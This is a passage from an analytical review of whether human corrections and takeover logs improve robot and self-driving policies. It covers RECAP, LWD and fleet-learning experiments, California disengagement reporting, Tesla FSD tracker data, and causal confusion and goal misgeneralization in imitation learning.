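| Cardboard boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput fell in the first round, then doubled in the second |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |

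The final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Most of the remaining failures in box assembly happened because time ran out.

The T-shirt result came entirely from practice. Amin and colleagues explain that the expert who had demonstrated the task found it hard to correct the robot as it approached the expert's own speed. They also don't expect corrections to improve speed, since taking over disrupts the motion. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

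It is unclear how much the corrections contributed to the other tasks. Amin and colleagues trained a version without the robots' own attempts, and it performed worse. But they ran this test on T-shirts and shorts, a task for which they report having no corrections, so only demonstrations remained. The result shows that the robots' attempts add something to demonstrations, but not how those attempts compare with corrections. They say that the relative value of attempts and corrections depends on the task and that using both generally works best, but they offer this as an observation without measuring it.

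In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. The preprint's main text attributes this entirely to the robot's own attempts, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same test. Because this conflict is unresolved, the 97% is evidence that the whole method can remove a specific fault, but not that practice alone can.

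The training method mattered. On T-shirts and shorts, two established reinforcement learning methods trained on the same data performed far worse than RECAP and improved little, if at all, on the demonstration-trained policy.

### Sixteen robots sharing one policy

RECAP works in batches. The robots collect attempts, the developers retrain the policy, and the robots start again. In January 2026, a system called SOP connected these stages so they could run continuously. Robots upload their attempts and any interventions to a central learner, which keeps training and sends updated policies back to the fleet. Wang and colleagues built Learning While Deploying (LWD) on SOP, adding a reinforcement learning method. In one eight-hour run of LWD, a finished attempt typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and a new policy reached the robots after 38 seconds.

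The researchers tested the method on 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks. Four tasks involved restocking or tidying grocery shelves. The other four, which usually took three to five minutes each, were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. All the robots ran the same policy, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on 336.6 hours of demonstrations.

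Before the robots started work, LWD trained this policy further on 652.5 hours of data. The data included the demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies, and 187.9 hours of "play", in which operators deliberately explored ways the task could go wrong. The robots then worked for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data. An operator could take over whenever an attempt needed correcting.

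| Policy | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| LWD before the robots started work | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| LWD after four hours of work | 99% | 91% | 95% |

(The grocery averages are calculated from Wang and colleagues' results for each task.)

The 95% includes partial credit on the long tasks, so it is not quite a success rate. A grocery attempt either succeeded or failed, but each step of a long task scored 1 if the robot completed it cleanly, 0.5 if it had a small flaw or took one retry, and 0 if it failed. A robot that cleanly completed seven of the eight steps in making tea but then failed to serve it would score 87.5%.

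LWD's lead over HG-DAgger also reflects the data each method could use. HG-DAgger had the same demonstrations and about 60 robot-hours of online data with interventions, but as an imitation method it could not learn from failed attempts or play. LWD was three points ahead before deployment. The four hours of deployment then added seven points overall and 12 on the long tasks.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often operators intervened in those four hours, or what happened without interventions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from them. Comparing the two baselines gives a hint. In this test, RECAP learned from the robots' unassisted attempts, while HG-DAgger learned from interventions as well as successful attempts. Their averages were equal, but RECAP did much better on tea (84% against 60%) and juice (82% against 66%), and HG-DAgger did better on packing shoes (90% against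 70%). This supports Amin and colleagues' view that the value of corrections depends on the task. However, RECAP had about twice as many robot-hours, and Wang and colleagues had adapted it to train on eight tasks together instead of one at a time.

### How LWD treats a correction

LWD stores the operator's actions like the robot's own and evaluates both by whether the attempt succeeded, so a correction isn't automatically treated as good. LWD trains a critic *Q*(*s*, *a*) to estimate the discounted chance of success after each action.

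Averaging the critic's values over the recorded actions causes a problem when corrections are rare. Suppose the data contains five recorded actions for a jammed juicer lid. In four of them the robot kept pushing, and the critic gives each a value of 0.2. In the fifth, an operator lifted the lid and turned it, and the critic gives that a value of 0.9. The average is 0.34, which makes the situation look nearly hopeless even though the operator has shown a way to fix it.

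LWD therefore learns the distribution of values in each situation and uses a high quantile as the situation's value. During online training, it starts from the 90th percentile and moves lower when the values are widely spread. With the five actions above, this gives 0.9 instead of 0.34. Replacing the distribution with a conventional single estimate reduced the final score on the long tasks from 91% to 78%. The method suits rare corrections, but it also helps with the robot's own rare successes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of interventions.

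Interventions also made it harder to assign credit. When LWD trained on stored data for the long tasks, it used targets that covered the next ten seconds. Targets that long worked less well during live operation, so the researchers shortened them to one second. They suggest that a longer target could include both the robot's action and the operator's, which would credit the robot with the operator's recovery. *Q-OIL* used two value functions to avoid a similar error.

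### Ninety-six robots and no new corrections

People can correct only a limited number of robots at once. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, in which robots improve a shared policy without human corrections, using only actions they performed themselves. Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned a VLA on human demonstrations for each of five tasks, then improved it with HG-DAgger while operators corrected several robots at once.

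From then on, the policy imitated successful attempts, and the failed ones determined which parts of those successes to practise most. Suppose a robot fails to close a phone box. The method takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions. It selects the ten closest matches and adds a second on either side. A short sequence of actions with sampling weight *w* then gets the new weight

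0.88*w* + *q*,

where *q* is the share of the sequence that lies inside a selected stretch. A sequence that every failure points to would approach a weight of 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. One that no failure points to would lose over 90% of its weight after 20 failures. The policy thus practises closing the box more often, and never copies the failed attempt.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had supplied no training data.

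| Task | Robots in training | Success after corrections | Success after the robots' own practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Average success was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after corrections and 97.3% after practice. Corrections raised success by 44.7 percentage points and practice by only 16.3, but practice removed 86% of the failures that remained when it began, compared with 70% for corrections. The order matters when comparing these gains, because practice started with a policy that corrections had already made fairly reliable.

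The results depended heavily on which successes were used for training. With 16 robots packing phones, the full method reached a success rate of 86.7%. When the researchers instead sampled evenly from the successful attempts, the rate was only 64.2%, well below the 79.2% at the start of training. Training a robot to imitate the successes in its log can evidently make it perform worse.

The amount of experience also affected the results. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets produced more data. With eight robots, the method made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling stools. With HG-DAgger, by contrast, adding robots helped at first, but success then levelled off on two tasks and fell on stool assembly. The paper suggests that operators may have reached the limit of what they could monitor, although the data also changed in other ways.

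The method also beat versions of RECAP and another reinforcement learning method by about 12 percentage points each. Both versions began from the same starting point and kept using corrections. Those corrections may still have been useful, since RECAP had just one round of training and the other method trained on a single robot.

### What a correction adds to a success label

In all three systems, people labelled the outcomes by hand. In the 96-robot run, they had 9,834 attempts to label over most of a working day, or about 24 a minute across the fleet. Operators also reset the scenes and watched for danger. A sensor that detected whether the box was closed could take over the labelling, but its labels would not show how to make an attempt work, as a correction can.

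That difference is largest when success is rare. To pack the phone box, a robot must complete six steps, placing five items and then closing the lid. If an early policy managed each step 60% of the time, it would complete all six in about one in 21 attempts (0.6⁶). At four minutes per attempt, one robot would produce a complete success about every 85 minutes, and most attempts would never reach the lid. If an operator repairs each failed step, the robot can practice closing the lid on every attempt.

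A large fleet could partly make up for the lack of corrections. At the same 4.7% success rate, 96 robots would together produce a complete success about once a minute. The researchers always began the practice stage with a corrected policy, so their results don't show whether enough robots could have started from demonstrations alone. The fleet would also need to complete every step occasionally, because otherwise there would be no example of that step to imitate.

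Corrections help less once the robot does the task about as well as the operator. The six people who controlled the robots remotely packed the phone box successfully in 75.0% of attempts, while the final policy succeeded in 98.3% by the same criteria. An operator who fails a quarter of the time can still rescue a robot from an obvious mistake, but training the policy to imitate all of that operator's actions would probably make it worse. For such a policy, a reliable check of whether each attempt succeeded is likely to be more useful than further corrections, provided that failures during practice are acceptable.

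### Known tasks and cheap failures

The final phone-packing policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94.1% to 99.5%. The true failure rate could be anywhere from one in 17 attempts to one in 200. At the measured rate of one in 60, a fleet making as many attempts per day as the 96 robots did in that run would fail about 160 times a day. A test of 120 trials would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

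The tests also cover tasks for which the developers already had plenty of data. Amin and colleagues evaluated each policy in the setting where they had gathered its corrections and practice attempts. The collar test used a single orange T-shirt in a fixed starting position. *Learning from Fleet Experience* moved its policies to unfamiliar robots, but these were the same model and did the same five tasks. Wang and colleagues ran a somewhat broader test, varying the products, shelf layouts and instructions in their grocery tasks.

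When one of these robots fails, someone usually has to refold a shirt or wipe up coffee. Because these failures usually do little harm, Wang and colleagues could include 187.9 hours of deliberately exploring them, and a fleet could learn from failed attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety. Engineers could not use deliberate failures to find out which successful drives a car should learn from if those failures included hitting pedestrians.

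The operators were also there specifically to watch the robots. None of these experiments tested policies trained with operators who were tired or busy with something else.

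## Measured results on the road

The evidence that takeover data improves real vehicles is weaker than the evidence for robots, because road tests are harder to repeat. A developer can give a robot the same phone box 120 times before retraining and 120 times after, but cannot send a car past the same pedestrian that often, and on public roads the traffic, weather and route differ from one drive to the next. Researchers have run controlled comparisons in simulators and small experiments with real vehicles. Large fleets collect far more takeovers, but their published figures do not separate the effect of this data from the effects of everything else that changed.

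### Bus takeovers replayed in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can change the training and hold everything else fixed. Ren and colleagues did this with their reconstructed fleet scenes, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues with takeovers from self-driving city buses. The bus planner had first learned from about a million samples of ordinary city driving. Whenever 30 frames of automated driving were followed immediately by 20 frames of manual control, the bus saved all 50 as a takeover.

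Many of these takeovers had nothing to do with the planner. To find the ones that did, the researchers replayed each takeover in simulation with the original planner in control, and kept 756 cases in which it consistently failed. Unlike DRARL, this filter can keep a case where the planner ran a red light in normal traffic. In one such case, which is one of the paper's two examples, the bus correctly detected the red light, but the planner still produced a path through the junction.

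The method, DTCCL (Disengagement-Triggered Contrastive Continual Learning), then creates variations of the seconds before each takeover. In the safe ones, it moves the bus slightly and checks that it can still avoid a collision, or removes road users that don't affect its path. In the unsafe ones, it might put a slow vehicle in front of the bus or push the bus towards a crash. The planner represents each situation as a list of numbers: *z* for the original, *z*⁺ for a safe variation and *z*⁻ for an unsafe one. Training reduces

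−log [ exp(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/τ) + exp(sim(*z*, *z*⁻)/τ)) ],

where sim measures how similar two representations are and τ controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the original becomes more similar to the safe variation than to the unsafe one. This teaches the planner to tell the situations apart, but not what to do in them. For that, it imitates the human's driving in the original and safe versions. A further term keeps it close to its previous version.

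The researchers tested the result on more than 2,500 scenes from past disengagements. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Planner | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeover training | 44.56 | 94.61 | 42.87 | 41.08 | 61.28 |
| Imitating the takeovers | 51.53 | 94.49 | 60.04 | 44.50 | 60.88 |
| Imitation with safe variations | 51.23 | 94.05 | 60.72 | 37.74 | 61.00 |
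| DTCCL | 69.66 | 96.48 | 85.67 | 75.42 | 58.70 |

Imitating the takeovers raised the overall score by about 7 points, and adding the safe variations didn't help further. The full method, DTCCL, added another 18 points. The paper reports DTCCL's improvement as 48.6%, once relative to direct retraining and once relative to the original planner, but its scores work out to 35% and 56%, respectively. The scores still support the claim that DTCCL did best by a wide margin.

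The original planner already avoided a collision in about 95% of these scenes, although a safety driver had taken over in all of them. Most of the improvement was in how far the bus got and how much room it left. Yang and colleagues attribute the slightly rougher ride to more conservative driving. That is hard to reconcile with a progress score that almost doubled, though perhaps the original planner often got stuck.

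The team describes a cycle in which buses receive the updated planner and return to service, but all the scores come from the team's own simulator. The team also doesn't say whether the test scenes included the 756 training cases. If so, the planner was trained on up to 30% of the scenes used to test it.

### Learning on a real vehicle

Researchers at Tsinghua University have been studying how to learn from disengagements for several years. In *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed a driving agent that improves automatically after a single disengagement, so engineers don't have to write a new rule for each failure.

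*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) reports a road experiment in which a real vehicle learned by reinforcement learning while a person took over when necessary. The policy started untrained, and for the first 10,000 steps it drove almost at random and needed frequent takeovers. At around 50,000 steps, the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate rose sharply. The rate had fallen again by 60,000 steps, and by 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route without help.

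This is direct evidence that a vehicle can learn a route under human correction. But the policy was nearly untrained at the start, whereas a production policy already drives well and rarely fails. The vehicle also learned from its own driving, so the takeovers don't explain all of its improvement.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes field tests with nine rounds of driving and retraining. The system computes a "fear" signal and compares it with a threshold to determine when the expert should take over. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in from the side, and the expert usually stops abruptly. Over the nine rounds, the system learned to steer behind the other vehicle instead. A policy that only imitated the expert would have kept stopping, so the result fits RLIF's premise that a policy can improve on the corrections it receives.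 However, this was one staged scenario, and it provides little evidence of how often the system would need help in ordinary traffic.

### Miles per disengagement

The best-known measure for vehicles on public roads is miles driven per disengagement. California published the underlying figures every year for companies with permits to test there. Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019 and Cruise averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). In 2020, the figures were 29,945 and 28,520, respectively (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*).

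Both companies had improved by a factor of about 2.3. The second reporting period ran from December 2019 to November 2020, when the pandemic emptied many roads. Both companies may have made great progress, but lighter traffic would also have helped both of their separately developed systems.

The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles in that period (California DMV, 2026), about twice the 4,498,066 miles given in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog drew attention to Nuro, whose average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646. Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles. At the previous year's rate it would have had about 77, so chance can't explain the change. But the figures don't show whether the software got worse, the routes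 got harder or the safety drivers became more cautious.

Nuro's disengagement figures also don't show whether it was counting the same events as other companies. The Robot Report noted that each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement. As written, the old definition excluded routine deactivations, but the California DMV now describes the same rule as covering them. A company that left them out would have reported fewer disengagements for the same driving.

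### What California counts now

California's rules adopted in April 2026 replace disengagements with a new measure, the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. The DMV explains in its reasons for the change that companies must report such a failure only when a test driver takes over in response to it.

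If a camera fails and the test driver takes the wheel, the takeover clearly counts. The rule is less clear when every sensor works but the policy doesn't slow down for a pedestrian and the driver brakes. A company could report this takeover, because the definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", or it could argue that nothing malfunctioned and the system just made a bad decision. If companies take the second view, the new figures will leave out many of the takeovers that a policy could learn from.

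Other new reports may fill part of the gap. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking, vehicle immobilisations, more detailed collision reports and miles travelled, though some provisions take effect later than others. Hard-braking reports should reveal some near-misses that a count of system failures would omit. Immobilisation reports, which apply only to driverless vehicles, can show when one gets stuck.

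The new rules also require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can test ordinary-sized vehicles without one, and another 50,000 before it can apply for commercial deployment. At Waymo's 2020 rate, a car would have fewer than two disengagements in 50,000 miles. That is too few to tell a good system from one that disengages twice as often, which is another reason for the DMV to ask for different evidence.

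### A better rate from the same policy

Suppose a policy needs a takeover every 500 miles in the city and every 5,000 miles on the motorway. A company that does 8,000 of its 10,000 test miles in the city will record about 16.4 takeovers, or one every 610 miles. If it does 8,000 miles on the motorway instead, it will record 5.6, or one every 1,786 miles. The distance between takeovers almost triples, although the policy hasn't changed. In *From Learning to Mastery*, by contrast, takeovers increased at 50,000 steps because the researchers had made the task harder.

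Instructions to safety drivers can have a similar effect. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in 50,000 miles, and in 60 of these cases the car would have corrected itself within two seconds. If the company tells drivers to wait two seconds longer, they will take over only 40 times, and the average distance between takeovers will rise from 500 miles to 1,250. But the logs will become worse training examples of how to drive, because at 15 metres per second each remaining correction starts 30 metres closer to the danger.

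Software can also retry a maneuver before handing control to the driver. For example, a car might misjudge a gap beside a delivery van, stop, back up and get through on the second attempt, where an earlier version might have handed over control after the first. Retrying is useful to the passenger, and the lower takeover rate does reflect a new ability. But the policy still misjudges the gap, and there is no longer a takeover log to use in correcting that error.

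Customers have more freedom than safety drivers because they can choose not to use the system. An owner who learns that the car handles one junction badly may drive through it manually every day. The log records a disengagement if she switches the system off just before the junction, but it contains no record of the problem if she waits until after the junction to switch the system on.

### Tesla's versions 13 and 14

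California's definition of an autonomous vehicle covers Levels 3 to 5, so its reports don't include the Level 2 systems in customers' cars. For Tesla's FSD, the main public substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, where owners voluntarily report their drives. Roth analysed the tracker's data on a personal blog in 2026. The table lists the version with the most data in each major release, followed by the average for the whole of version 14.

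| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| Version 14 overall, to June 2026 | 1,950 |

Roth puts the gain from version 13 to version 14 at five- to eightfold, but the figures in the table give a factor of 2.7 or 4.9, depending on which row represents version 14. The rows for versions 11 and 12 differ by only one mile, although Roth describes version 12 as the move to an end-to-end system, which should be able to learn more directly from recorded driving.

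Version 14.1 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement among a small group of early users, before later versions brought the average down to 1,950. If those users had driven 9,300 miles and had one critical disengagement, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles per critical disengagement. That range includes the later average, so the apparent decline may only reflect the small number of early drives.

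Version 14.2 also came with a free trial for about 1.5 million cars, which brought in many inexperienced users. Roth argues that these users don't explain the drop, because leaving out testers with under 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. But a difference of half a point could mean that the distance between critical disengagements had halved. If an average drive is ten miles, one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles affects 0.5% of drives, and one every 1,000 miles affects 1%. The 50-mile cutoff also leaves in testers with little experience, such as those who have driven 60 miles.

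Comparing the same people on both versions avoids part of this problem. Among 17 such testers, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 improved or stayed level. The data gives a rate only for people who had at least one critical disengagement on each version. It omits people who had them only on the earlier version and people who had them only on version 14, so it isn't clear which way the sample is biased.

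The tracker data moderately support the idea that owners had fewer serious problems with version 14 than with version 13, but they give almost no support to any particular explanation. For example, the share of drives without any disengagement fell in version 14.3.2, even among experienced testers. Roth blames a rewritten compiler, the program that translates the neural network into instructions for the car's computer. If that is right, a change unrelated to training data was enough to lower that share.

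Roth also compares Tesla's 1,950 miles with the roughly 30,000 city miles Waymo drove between disengagements when it removed its safety drivers, and extrapolates that Tesla will reach an equivalent level in about 2031. The Tesla figure comes from customers' reports of critical disengagements, while the Waymo figure counts disengagements by professional drivers under California's rules. The forecast is based on six data points, and by 2032 the top of its 90% interval is about 100 times the bottom.

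### What Tesla says and what its former staff saw

Tesla executives have called FSD ten times safer than human drivers, and Musk claimed 85% fewer crashes in a chart he showed shareholders. A 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by Telegraph India, found that Tesla had compared its own crashes that set off airbags with a federal count of crashes in which a tow truck removed a vehicle. Many crashes that need a tow truck don't set off an airbag, and Reuters estimated that this mismatch alone inflated the claim threefold. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet. It didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

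Even a fair comparison would measure the policy and the driver supervising it together. When FSD heads for a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the incident does not appear in the crash statistics. Either better policies or more attentive drivers would lower the crash rate.

Reuters also interviewed nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Hundreds of people in a Utah office review clips from customers' cars, mark good and bad driving, and pass problems to the engineers. They see only the clips managers assign them. A group in Palo Alto, informally called the "trauma team", has special permission to view near-misses with pedestrians. Two former employees described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise people in a crossing.

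These accounts confirm that Tesla's staff review takeovers, including late ones. They can't show how often FSD fails, because Tesla chooses clips for review partly because they contain problems. Seven of the labellers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, but months of watching failures might make anyone distrust even a fairly safe system. Reuters did not see the videos.

In *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable*, Jacobs reports one former worker's recollection that measures such as how often drivers intervene "would go up and down like the stock market" between updates. If so, each round of new data didn't reliably reduce interventions. One person's recollection is thin evidence, and some of the movement could be the same kind of noise that affects the tracker. But the remark suggests that Tesla has internal figures that could provide much better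 evidence on this than anything it has published.

Four of the former employees also said that staff had mapped routes and trained the software on particular hazards before public demonstrations. Jacobs adds that teams spent weeks labelling lane markings, kerbs and traffic signals for the Austin robotaxi service and for a 2024 event at a film studio. Good driving on those routes would be weak evidence of the value of takeovers collected elsewhere.

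### A comparison that would settle it

A new version of a driving system is usually trained on more data of every kind, and often has a larger network or a faster computer. If takeovers then fall by half, the takeover logs might account for most of the improvement or none of it. Comparing the new version with the old one can't separate these causes, however many miles the cars drive.

Developers could instead train two policies from the same starting point, with the same network, computer and amount of training. One would learn from takeover logs, and the other from an equal quantity of ordinary human driving recorded at the same places. This comparison matters because, in experiments by Mandlekar and colleagues, robots sometimes gained no more from interventions than from ordinary demonstrations. Neither the bus planner study nor the fleet study included this control. Matching the places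 would also show whether the corrections themselves are useful or whether takeovers help only by identifying where to collect data.

The company would assign the two policies to cars at random, over the same weeks and in the same areas, without telling the drivers which one they had. Reviewers who also didn't know which policy each car had could judge the recordings, counting near-collisions and hard braking as well as takeovers. If they counted only takeovers, a policy that made drivers less watchful might appear to have improved.

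A large fleet can easily drive enough miles to measure the effect of takeover training. Suppose the training reduces critical disengagements by 20% from Tesla's rate of one every 1,950 miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need to drive about 700,000 miles, assuming the events are independent. Split among the 1.5 million cars in the free trial, the total for both groups is less than a mile per car. At its 2025 mileage and disengagement rate, Nuro would need almost three years to detect the same reduction, so smaller developers understandably rely on simulators.

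Detecting a change in crashes would take much longer. Roth cites a Tesla figure of one major crash per 5.3 million miles of supervised driving. At that rate, detecting a 20% reduction would require about 1.9 billion miles in each group, or about 2,500 miles for each of the 1.5 million cars across both groups.

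## Whether corrections change the learned rule or only patch cases

After developers retrain a driving policy on takeovers from a busy crossing, it may brake for pedestrians everywhere or only at that crossing. The takeover rate on that route would fall either way, but the difference would show when the cars drive on new streets. Which outcome occurs depends partly on what was wrong with the original policy.

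### A missing skill or a wrong rule

Suppose a car heads for a pedestrian without slowing, and the driver takes over and brakes. Two different faults can produce the same log of this event. The policy may be unable to plan the stop, for example because nobody in its training data had to stop within 20 metres. Or it may be able to stop but have learned the wrong rule for when to do so, one that agreed with the right rule throughout training.

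Causal confusion occurs when a policy trained to imitate an expert mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. Ordinary recordings barely contradict this rule. The light lags the pedal by one frame, so if the expert brakes for three seconds at ten frames a second, the rule is wrong only in the first braking frame and the frame where the expert releases the pedal. In 100 seconds of driving with one such stop, that is two frames out of 1,000. But when the policy drives, the light starts off, so the policy doesn't brake and the light never comes on. If the developers hide the dashboard, the policy learns to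 respond to pedestrians instead.

Driving policies can make this mistake even without a view of the dashboard, because many take the car's speed and recent motion as input, and a car that is already slowing usually continues to slow. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which a policy that was given the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that wasn't. When the two policies drove, the one given the path covered only about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) finds the same weakness in many recent planners, which mix the car's own motion with the camera data early on and so let the planner rely on that motion instead of the scene.

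This fault is a form of goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the system must be capable of the intended goal, provisionally meaning that developers could quickly tune it to achieve that goal. The brake-light policy probably meets this condition, but a policy that can't plan a short stop doesn't.

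### The argument that takeovers repair wrong rules

Takeovers look like a good remedy for a wrong rule, because they happen just when the rule has led the policy into trouble. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some takeovers happen in situations where the wrong rule and the right rule disagree.
2. The correction shows which rule is right.
3. Retraining replaces the wrong rule instead of adding an exception to it.
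4. The policy's behaviour in other situations survives the retraining.

### Do takeovers happen where the rules disagree?

Driver corrections give little evidence against the brake-light policy's wrong rule, which is to brake when the brake light is on. The policy never starts to brake, so the driver has to take over with a pedestrian ahead and the light off. As soon as the driver brakes, the light comes on, and the wrong rule agrees again with the correct one, which is to brake for the pedestrian. In a three-second correction, only one of the 30 frames contradicts the wrong rule, and HG-DAgger would train on just those 30 frames. Under DAgger, the policy stays in control while the expert labels each frame "brake", so the light stays off and every frame contradicts the wrong rule. Relabelling the 1.5 seconds before a takeover as braking would add 15 such frames to the log, which is another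 reason to use that period.

Theory also supports this. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a proof that models which learn while acting for themselves can eventually recover the expert's behaviour, even when the expert sees things the models can't. Models that learn from recordings of the expert may instead rely on misleading features. A takeover log is somewhere between the two, because the policy brought the car into the situation but the human performed most of the actions that the model is trained to copy.

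A wrong rule also has to cause visible trouble before anyone takes over. A policy that always plans short, slow paths may rarely come near pedestrians, even if it ignores them.

### Does the correction show which rule is right?

Braking with the light off rules out "brake only when the light is on", but it fits "brake at this crossing" and "brake beside a red shop front" as well as "brake for pedestrians". *CIVIL* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for a robot picking up a cup next to a bowl. If the bowl is always ten centimetres to the right of the cup, then reaching for the cup and reaching ten centimetres to the left of the bowl are the same movement. Infinitely many mixtures of the two rules fit the demonstrations equally well. A correction made after someone has moved the bowl would distinguish between these two rules, but it would not show whether the robot also relies on the colour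 of the table. *GABRIL* (2025) tries to reduce the ambiguity by recording where the human looks.

Records of failure can also suggest the wrong cause. In an experiment reported in *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls occurred more often in front of a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, which then fell, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which covers the same experiment, reports that a method based on telling failed states from successful ones identified the stacked book as the cause. The stacked book was present in every failure of this kind, but the robot was responding to the background. The researchers raised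 success to 84% without new corrections by tracing the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of white and rebalancing the training set.

### Does retraining replace the rule?

A large network can fit a correction by learning an exception, such as braking at one particular crossing, and still apply the old rule everywhere else. Whether this happens depends on how often, and in how many settings, the training data includes cases where the old rule and the corrected one lead to different actions.

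Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to ignore it. This is encouraging, but those levels were part of the training from the start, whereas takeovers arrive after the policy has learned its rule. In another of their games, a mouse learned to run to the upper right corner of a maze because the cheese was always there. When they varied the cheese's position within a small region around that corner, the mouse still relied on location, even though that rule was now sometimes wrong.

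Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The agent had enough information in training to learn the right goal, since only apples earned a reward, but the wrong goal had worked well enough. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had plenty of experience without monsters and behaved correctly.

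The most useful evidence for robots comes from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* by Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own instruction and camera position. When they swapped the pairings, the robot often did the task that had been paired with the camera position in training instead of the one in the instruction.

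| Training data | Degree of reliance on the camera position (0 is best) | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With artificial views from the other camera position | 0.15 | 55% |
| With a third object, filmed from both positions | 0 | 75% |

The third object linked the two sets, because the same instruction now appeared with both camera positions. More variety doesn't always help. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success in unfamiliar pairings fell to zero.

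Takeovers could easily produce the second kind of variety. The self-driving buses' disengagements clustered at particular points on the route, so a retrained policy could learn a separate response for each junction. To teach it to respond to pedestrians rather than to the location, developers would need recordings of pedestrians at many junctions, and of the troublesome junction with nobody crossing. Changing the training method may also help. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that VLAs built on different vision-language models vary greatly in how readily they learn visual shortcuts, and that training them to ignore irrelevant visual cues often eliminated the shortcuts.

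### Choosing between rules directly

De Haan and colleagues avoid relying on ordinary retraining to find the right rule. They first train a single network to act under every possible assumption about which inputs matter:

π_G(*X*) = *f*(*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*).

*X* is the list of inputs, and *G* is a list of ones and zeros of the same length. The symbol ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, so a zero in *G* hides the matching input. With three inputs (pedestrian, brake light, position in lane) there are 2³ = 8 versions of the policy. The method picks a version in one of two ways. The first is to query the expert in situations where the versions' actions differ most, such as a pedestrian ahead with the light off, and keep the version that best matches the answers. The second is to run different versions on the task and keep the inputs associated with high total reward.

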